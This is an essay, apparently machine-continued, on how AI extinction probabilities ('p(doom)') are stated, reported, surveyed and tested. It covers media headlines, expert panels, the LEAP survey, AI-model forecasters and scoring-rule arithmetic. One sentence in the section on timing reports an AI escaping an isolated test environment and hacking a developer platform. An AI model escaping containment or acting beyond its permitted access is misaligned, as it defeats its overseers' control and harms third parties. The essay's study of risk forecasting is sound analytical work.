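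Warnings without numbers can also change in retelling, and people can still confuse one kind of doom with another. In September, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him accurately, but the headline would lead most readers to think he had predicted extinction.

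### What happened to the disclaimers

Hinton has warned against taking such numbers, including his own, seriously. In August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Scribner printed this warning alongside his estimate of 10% to 20%. The economist and columnist Tim Harford reports in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that Hinton said in a BBC interview that 10% was "not unreasonable" but "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

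Zeteo summarized Hinton as saying on the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of extinction "is a reasonable estimate". That is a stronger claim than the one Harford quotes, because someone who thinks 10% is not unreasonable could think the same of 1% or 40%.

Constantin used a headline that began "OpenAI board member" and put Christiano's statement that he spoke as a private citizen directly below it. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, kept his emphasis on how uncertain the timing was. In these examples, disclaimers usually appeared in the article but not in the headline, which is the only part many people read.

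Even readers who see the disclaimer may give it little weight. The engineer Jake Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most non-technical people assume they are hearing an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but a layperson could take "personally" to mean that he was not speaking for Anthropic, rather than that the number had no model behind it. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says readers end up trusting the speaker's reputation because there is no method to trust.

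### The number, the speaker or the moment

Hubinger's post spread widely, but so did posts without a number. The table shows the views of five posts from the same week.

| Post | Author's position | Probability given | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation announcement | Leaving Anthropic | None | 169 million by 13 September |
| Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all" | Leaving Anthropic | None | 24.1 million by 10 September |
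| Hubinger's reply | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | 40.2 million by 10 September |
| Anna Wang's statement that her peers commonly share Coxon's view | Technical staff at Anthropic | None | 2.0 million by 10 September |
| Jason Wolfe's reply to Hubinger | Technical staff at OpenAI | None; he said he didn't know | 0.5 million by 10 September |

The best evidence that the number mattered is that Hubinger's reply had more views than the post it answered. But Hubinger was also far more senior than Coxon, still worked at Anthropic, and admitted that the company had no plan for superintelligence. Any of these could have attracted readers. The most viewed post contained no probability, and its view count comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post written three days after the other counts were taken.

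Similar numbers had also long been public. Axios pointed out that Hinton's 10% to 20% and Amodei's 25% were well known before September. Lichtenberg doesn't mention Yampolskiy's 99.99% among the earlier warnings that drew wide attention, though it should have caused a greater stir than "more than 10%" if exactness had been the attraction.

Paddo thinks the speakers' positions made the difference. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post got about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. According to paddo, staff at those companies stayed silent after the earlier resignations, whereas this time Hubinger and other current researchers publicly agreed. Two of them called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". But senior people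 had spoken out before and drawn a smaller political response. Lichtenberg notes that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development.

Others emphasise the timing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that this incident and recent AI breakthroughs in mathematics made people more receptive to warnings than they had been before. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes a colleague who adds worries about data centres and jobs. The timing would explain why Coxon got so much more attention than Sharma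 had seven months earlier, but not why the July letter, which also followed the escape, got less.

Publicity also helped. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his announcement, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) and describes an organised ideological group with a practised media strategy. Lambert accepts that people coordinated but thinks nobody involved expected the story to spread so far. Planned publicity can explain strong attention on the first day more easily than it can explain 169 million views.

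Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible gaffe or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful a company's technology is. Coxon had denied in advance that this was a stunt, and by Goertzel's account he had left the company two months before he would have received his first shares. Commercial motives would give readers a reason to distrust the number, but readers couldn't tell from those motives whether it is too high or too low.

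Seniority, recent incidents and publicity coincided in September, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, the episode is weak evidence that precision wins influence, because Hubinger gave only a lower bound and the most popular post gave no figure.

It is also unclear how much influence the posts had beyond attracting attention. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he had started before Coxon resigned. Garfinkle adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out taking the company public in 2026 over AI safety concerns. None of these people is known to have acted because of Hubinger's 10%.

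### A useful shorthand, or the wrong conversation

One defence of p(doom) is that people can use it to say that the risk is not negligible. A commenter in the forum discussion recalls that many people used to dismiss work on existential risk as a kind of mathematical blackmail, in which even a tiny chance of extinction seemed to justify spending any amount of money because the future could contain an astronomical number of people. Saying "10%" answers this objection, because a 10% chance of everyone dying matters even if we ignore distant generations.

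An estimate doesn't have to be accurate to show that society needs a serious plan. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve before 2029 until it is more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that the gap was not very important, because either figure is high enough to require such a plan. Similarly, a homeowner who would buy fire insurance at a risk of 1 in 1,000 doesn't need to know whether the real risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 50.

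This defence works only if the figure is reliably above the level at which people should act. Cantrill doubts that the claim of extinction is even roughly right. He argues that AI can act in the physical world only through systems that people build and control, and he wants evidence in proportion to such an extraordinary claim. Saying "more than 10%" to someone who believes the risk is one in a million only restates the disagreement. Another commenter in the forum discussion points out that people who warn of doom also avoid the usual penalty for overconfidence, because they ask for resources now and don't expect to be around if they are right.

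Gold would rather researchers explain how things could go wrong and leave out the numbers. That would avoid false precision, but readers may not be able to tell from a vague warning how likely the researcher thinks the danger is. Coxon's "could kill us all" fits both a 1% chance and a 90% chance. Hubinger at least told readers that he considered the danger substantial. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he credits Hubinger with being clear about the event he meant.

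Harford makes a different objection, which would apply even if the numbers were accurate. He tells a story about planners at a major mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they didn't consider that people would want that power in laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. Similarly, an official who somehow knew that p(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know which dangers to guard against or how.

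He also suspects that people make many forecasts as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, rather than to guide decisions. He would rather discuss how to regulate AI, defend against foreseeable harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, and stop AI from killing everyone. He doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to begin that discussion.

The events of September partly support his view. Cantrill, Gold and Shendruk responded to Hubinger by arguing about whether he should have given a number, and wrote much less about his admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. But politicians did start discussing treaties and pauses, and they might have ignored a careful paper on safeguards.

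Agreeing about the danger also did very little to help people agree on policy. Coxon wanted governments to consider a temporary ban on making AI models more capable. Amodei said he mostly agreed with him, but a day earlier he had proposed slowing down without halting the training of new models. Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two, found it much easier to agree on what to do.

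## AI risk estimates from expert panels, surveys and AI forecasters

A journalist who wants a p(doom) can get almost any number by choosing whom to ask. Surveys and panels reduce this problem by asking many people the same question. They use elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people. Their results look more like measurements than Hinton's guess does because they come with a sample size and often a margin of error, but every answer is still a subjective probability. The organisers also choose whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the answers, and these choices can change the result by much more than the margin of error.

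### From many opinions to one number

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published three forecasters' probabilities for an accidental biological or chemical disaster: 10%, 2% and 0.8%. Their average is 4.3% and their median is 2%. Samotsvety combined them into a published estimate of 2.6% using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single high answer than an ordinary average does.

The choice between median and mean mattered more in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A newspaper could honestly report either figure, but the mean is more than three times the median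 because some very high answers pull it up.

When people disagree strongly enough, the average of their estimates may represent nobody's view. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the groups were the same size, their average would be about 10%, which is half the concerned group's estimate and over 80 times the sceptical group's.

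### What the Delphi study's interval measures

Saeri and colleagues ran their three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. One of the 24 risks was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could lead to mass harm. On average, experts put 21.5% of their points for this risk on the catastrophic level.

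The 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, comes from bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the real one, so that some experts appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval, so it reflects only chance variation in which experts took part.

Working backwards from the interval gives an idea of how much the experts disagreed. For an average of independent answers,

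**half the width of the 95% interval ≈ 1.96 × standard deviation of the answers / √(number of experts)**

Half the interval's width is about 4.75 points, and 120 of the 272 experts listed dangerous capabilities among their fields. If all 120 answered, the standard deviation was about 27 points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have given figures far below the average, and a minority much higher ones.

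Suppose 90 experts said 7% and 30 said 65%. Their average would be 21.5%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 26%. This is almost exactly the published result, yet none of the 120 answers lies inside the interval, and the median is 7%. The real answers were surely less neatly divided, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

Even well-informed readers can misinterpret such intervals. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post about an earlier study, one reader said the 95% intervals for extinction risk seemed quite narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Another replied that the intervals described what the median member of each group would forecast and left out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

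That omission can be large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from LEAP, a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly. Roughly half of the total variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and the other half came from disagreement between experts.

Saeri and colleagues also caution that their panelists were AI risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters.

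### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in any of eight other areas. Its examples of comparable damage included several countries losing power and a global loss of privacy. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting many people to die.

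The thresholds for deaths and money are far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage. At that rate, the $100 billion threshold corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, less than a twentieth of the million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% mark.

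This matters because the 10% mark was part of the study's main finding. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public web page, says the 18 risks "carry" this probability, as if it were a measured property, though the next sentence attributes it to experts.

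The 18 figures also don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is, because that depends on how much the risks overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the chance could be much closer to the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

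Scribner included a bar chart of the study's results in his Axios article on how AI could kill everyone. He kept the dates and the condition that current practices continue, but the chart's description uses the term "catastrophic harm" without defining it. The article then describes AI that escapes control and helps make biological weapons. Many readers would conclude that experts see a 21.5% chance of something like that by 2030. One bar gives 12.8% for false information, which is a clue that the chart is not about extinction.

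### Slow progress, rapid progress and AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered a much larger disaster. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists selected for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths.

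They did this for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

In September, the institute put a similar question to AI models and launched a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) to show their answers. Its first forecasts came from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, then gives a probability with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four probabilities.

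| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve.

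The experts' unconditional figures depend on how likely they think rapid progress is. An expert who gave it a 24% chance and otherwise expected slow progress would arrive at

**0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% ≈ 0.3%**

for 2030. The calculation is only rough, because medians don't combine this way and it leaves out moderate progress. But it shows that two experts who agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be could still give very different overall estimates if they disagree about how likely it is.

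LEAP's own estimate of that likelihood ran into trouble. Karger, Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario. In fact, the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose that scenario in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 12% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer to the survey question is

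**0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15% ≈ 23%**

which is almost twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after outside readers pointed out the error, which affected one of 18 questions. It had a good reason for asking about the panel's future opinion, because it can count the panel's answers in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. But if the researchers could confuse the two questions when writing the report, some experts probably did too when answering, so nobody knows exactly what the 23% measures.

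The AI models' forecasts for 2050 varied too, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A headline figure such as 0.47% therefore looks more exact than the method can justify, though the institute also publishes each model's forecast.

The four models are also a small and closely related panel. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and they all search online, so they may use the same articles or even LEAP's results. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people who worked separately.

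The membership of this panel will change too, because the institute uses the models that score highest on a general measure of AI capability. If a new model with a forecast of 7% replaced Opus 5 and the other three forecasts stayed the same, the median for 2050 would rise from 6% to at least 6.5%, even though nothing had happened to make anyone more worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models make new forecasts every week. Harford's October column gave the figure for 2050 as less than 5%, whereas the launch post gave 6%. An update could explain the difference, and anyone who quotes the dashboard should give the date.

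The institute defends using AI by arguing that the best models now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but adds that researchers still need to learn how far they succeed on other kinds of questions.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Saeri's 21.5% by 2030 is about 72 times LEAP's unconditional 0.3%. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference in the size of the event, because LEAP's experts gave a far higher figure for a smaller event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031.

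| Step | Change in the estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same experts, smaller event | 0.3% to about 16% | About 52 |
| Smaller event in LEAP, catastrophe in the Delphi study | About 16% to 21.5% | About 1.4 |

The second step looks small partly because several differences may cancel out. LEAP's smaller event needs only 50 deaths, which makes it more likely than a catastrophe in the Delphi study. The Delphi experts, however, had to assume no new precautions, and Saeri and colleagues reported a mean, which high answers can raise. But their 21.5% covers only one of the 24 risks. Without a survey that changes these factors one at a time, the split between definitions and real disagreement is an estimate.

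Even specialists often compare estimates without accounting for differences in definition. The institute's launch post for the dashboard opens by contrasting LEAP's low figures with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei had spoken of things going really badly and mentioned neither extinction nor a date. The figures differ in large part because people were forecasting different outcomes, but the post presents the contrast as proof that forecasts "vary wildly".

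Definitions explain much less of the gap between LEAP's experts and the AI models. Both estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the models' estimate for 2050 was three times as high. The experts answered three or four months before the models, and so before the incidents and warnings of that summer, but we can't tell from the survey whether they would have changed their minds.

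It is also hard to decide which disasters AI has caused. A reader commenting on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post about the Delphi study, asked whether AI had increased the risks or had just become associated with them because people now use it in almost everything. Some LEAP participants similarly said it was hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part.

LEAP's figures are a rough indication that its experts think AI would add to total catastrophic risk, and are not only relabelling existing dangers. With slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which implies a total of around 7%. With rapid progress, the estimates were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. The total rises by about eight points, as much as the AI estimate does. If the experts were only relabelling existing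 dangers, the AI estimate would rise but the total would not.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures don't represent current opinion. The tournament is still useful because the participants had months to argue with one another. According to a post by Hadshar and the institute, there were 169 participants, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. They made forecasts, explained their reasons, discussed them in teams, and could then revise their answers.

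The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (10% of humanity dies) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups differed most about AI. The AI experts estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, and the superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of that. Saeri and colleagues cite the 3% figure but attribute it to the tournament's forecasters, not to the AI experts specifically.

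*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his written comments and forgetting the details in the meantime, and another wished they could have talked on calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

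The disagreement may have been about more than AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too. Perhaps some people think civilisation is more fragile than others do, and an argument about how AI systems work would not change that. The most and least worried participants also made similar forecasts on many questions about the next few years, so events in those years may do little to show who is right.

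The participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This is only weak evidence that the lower figures are correct, because someone who shares the majority's view can predict it easily whether or not the majority is right.

Superforecasters are not sceptical of every AI risk. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they put the chance of an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, above the experts' 62%.

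### Five percent, or 1 in 15 million

The tournament's researchers also surveyed the public about the risk of human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In another version of the survey that asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

A person can't reasonably hold both beliefs, so at least one of the formats must have strongly influenced the answers. People who see a percentage scale may think mainly of whole numbers between 1 and 99, where 5% seems small. Odds bring to mind lotteries and lightning strikes, for which "1 in a million" is a familiar figure. The two versions also included different examples of probabilities, which could have influenced the answers too.

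Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about whether experts would be as easily influenced as the public. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought experts would be less affected because most had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect on experts could be much smaller than on the public and still be large. For example, if a switch to odds lowered their estimates ten thousandfold, 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. He wanted the institute to test the experts directly.

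Both arguments are plausible, but neither is evidence. A good experiment would split experts into four groups, each answering in either percentages or odds after seeing examples of either common or rare events. This would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. The tournament's experts may also have been anchored by their briefing material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

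Other formats have built-in limits. An expert in the Delphi study who spread her points evenly over the five severity levels would have put 20% on catastrophe, close to the 21.5% average. An even spread gives a mean severity of 3 out of 5, and the experts' mean was 3.49, so they did not all spread their points evenly. But an expert who thought catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance would have had to give it a tiny fraction of one point.

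### Who answers

The audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 gave some of the highest estimates in any survey. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He and his interviewer, the physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before the event was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median for a similarly worded question.

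Kestin and Soares attribute much of the difference to self-selection, since people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. The questions also differed. Respondents to the Harvard survey were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. Kestin and Soares counted the lowest range, "under 5%", as 2.5%, so the average would have been 2.5% even if everyone in the audience had put the risk at one in a million.

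After about an hour of talk and questions, the median rose to around 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people didn't change their answers. The median rose more because people answered in ranges, and it jumped from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Newcomers' estimates and confidence rose most. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, eight kept their answers and two lowered them. The audience heard mainly one side, although Kestin raised counterarguments, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

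Expert panels can have a milder form of the same problem. Saeri and colleagues recruited through a public sign-up form as well as invitations. Of the 826 people they invited through their database and colleagues' recommendations, 20% completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

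Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 50% and 900 put it at 2%. The field's average is 6.8%. If 30% of the worried researchers answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, the 120 answers average 14%, with a 95% bootstrap interval from about 10% to 18%. The interval misses the field's average because bootstrapping can only resample people who replied. The median is 2% in both the survey and the whole field.

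Selection can also make estimates too low. People who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone may decide not to build it, in which case a survey of AI researchers would miss them. Kestin and Soares suggest this as one reason the researchers' median of 5% might understate the risk.

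## Whether AI risk probabilities can be tested and used in policy

Selection could bias surveys of AI risk in either direction, and nobody can find out which by comparing the answers with outcomes. IHME issued enough forecasts for critics to show that its intervals were miscalibrated, but someone who gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 has made only one forecast. If humanity survives, that outcome will be consistent with her estimate, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. So neither she nor her critics can show whether the estimate is calibrated.

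Some faults in an estimate can be seen without knowing the outcome. For example, the public's median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another. We can also see when an estimate is falsely precise or has no reasoning behind it.

Repeated short-range forecasts could eventually build up a record. If someone gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover every year and is right each time, the chance of 29 years without a takeover is 0.9²⁹, or less than 5%. Such a run would therefore be good evidence that the 10% figure was too high. But 29 years is a long time to wait, and a record of extinction forecasts could only count against the people who made them, because no one would be left to record that they were right.

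### No comparable cases and no accepted theory

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues against using these numbers in government, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that all three fail for AI extinction. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research.

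A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. Using a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have tried to estimate AI risk by comparing AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from these comparisons whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

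The blogger Scott Alexander also doubts that past cases can settle the matter. His *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes two ways to calculate a base rate. One counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and gives a rate near 0%. The other counts about a dozen times that an ancestral human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out, and gives a rate near 100%. Choosing between them requires the same arguments about AI that the base rate was supposed to replace.

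But a lack of comparable cases doesn't make the risk low. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. There is no precedent for this, but nobody would therefore conclude that the ship is harmless.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. With data from nuclear weapons tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this works because asteroids are a purely physical system. People who try to model AI usually estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but that estimate doesn't show whether people could control the resulting AI.

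But the asteroid risk is unusually easy to model. Governments also plan for nuclear escalation, although they have no reliable theory of it and their evidence is limited to one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several near misses. If policy required a model as good as the asteroid one, officials would have to ignore most of the largest risks they face.

### Estimates based on judgement

Without cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found them speculative. One reason was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

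Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving numbers anyway. If engineers say people are "unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, a space agency can't tell whether the engineers mean 5% or 25%, and it might plan differently for each. A percentage conveys how likely the engineers think it is without claiming to show how much they know. For example, someone can give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin she knows is fair and to one she suspects is biased in an unknown direction.

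He goes further and says that a person with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This rule fails with three possibilities. An ignorant person would have to give 50% each to AI killing everyone, AI taking over but leaving people alive, and AI staying under control, which adds up to 150%. His main point still holds, because anyone who finds 50% absurd must be relying on something she knows, such as how rarely new technologies destroy the world, and she can then say what estimate it leads her to.

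Alexander's best evidence is that good forecasters are calibrated on unique events. Of the events to which Samotsvety gives a 17% chance, such as a president's impeachment, about 17% happen. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this defence, and Alexander accepts that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI than in probabilities about politics. They disagree about whether skill at forecasting politics is any evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction from AI.

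Changes in a forecast can also be informative, even if its level is unreliable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were meanwhile publishing confident articles on both sides. However, people agree less about which events should raise or lower an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

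Readers don't necessarily understand a percentage better than a word. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would associate that label with a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into exact numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

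### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still ask people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could reveal whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of a better score than G?

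They estimate about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, and conclude that nobody could detect G's fault in practice. The logarithmic score, with lower values better, is

**score = −ln(probability given to what happened)**

The two forecasters' scores differ only when the true probability p is below 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F does better by about 0.01 − p. If it does happen, G does better by ln(0.01 / p). Over a thousand events with a true probability of 0.2%, F gains 0.008 on each of the 998 that don't happen, or 8.0 in total, and loses 1.6 on each of the two that do. She finishes ahead by about 4.8 points.

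Averaging over all probabilities from 0 to 1, and writing ε for G's floor of 0.01, gives

**F's expected lead per forecast ≈ ε² / 4 = 0.000025**

If F and G forecast the same events, the variance of that lead is also about ε² / 4. After N forecasts, F's expected lead is 0.000025 × N, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that number. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, so

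**N ≈ 1.645² / 0.000025 ≈ 108,000**

This is about a thousandth of the published figure. Roughly 1,080 of those events would have a true probability below 1%, and about five of these would happen. The normal distribution behind the figure of 1.645 is a rough approximation when so few events happen, and an exact calculation gives nearly 140,000.

F needs many more forecasts if she and G forecast different events, as in the original thought experiment, because she might then score worse only because her events were harder to predict. The variance of the difference between their scores rises to about 0.5 per forecast, 20,000 times its earlier value, so F needs about 2 billion forecasts. The published figure is about 20 times too low for this case because its formula, 1/ε⁴, leaves out constant factors.

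| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's figure | Same events | Different events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | About 110,000 | About 2 billion |
| Quadratic (Brier) | About 1 trillion | About 80,000 | About 2 trillion |

Tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions, so the third column applies. The fault is therefore far easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor say, but detecting it would still take 110,000 questions, far more than a human forecaster could answer, and the whole 2022 tournament had only 172.

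### What a test of rare events would need

Most of those 110,000 forecasts are wasted, because F and G agree about any event with a probability above 1%. If organisers asked only about events that F rates below 1%, they would need about 1,100 questions (1,400 by the exact calculation), which is a lot of work for a person but not for an AI forecaster.

Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who puts AI extinction at 1% with one who puts it at 1 in a million. Suppose they disagreed in the same way about 300 unrelated dangers, and none happened. If the first forecaster were right, the chance of this would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Showing that the second was right would be much harder, because it would take about three million forecasts of dangers that didn't happen to be equally sure that the true rate was no higher than 1 in a million.

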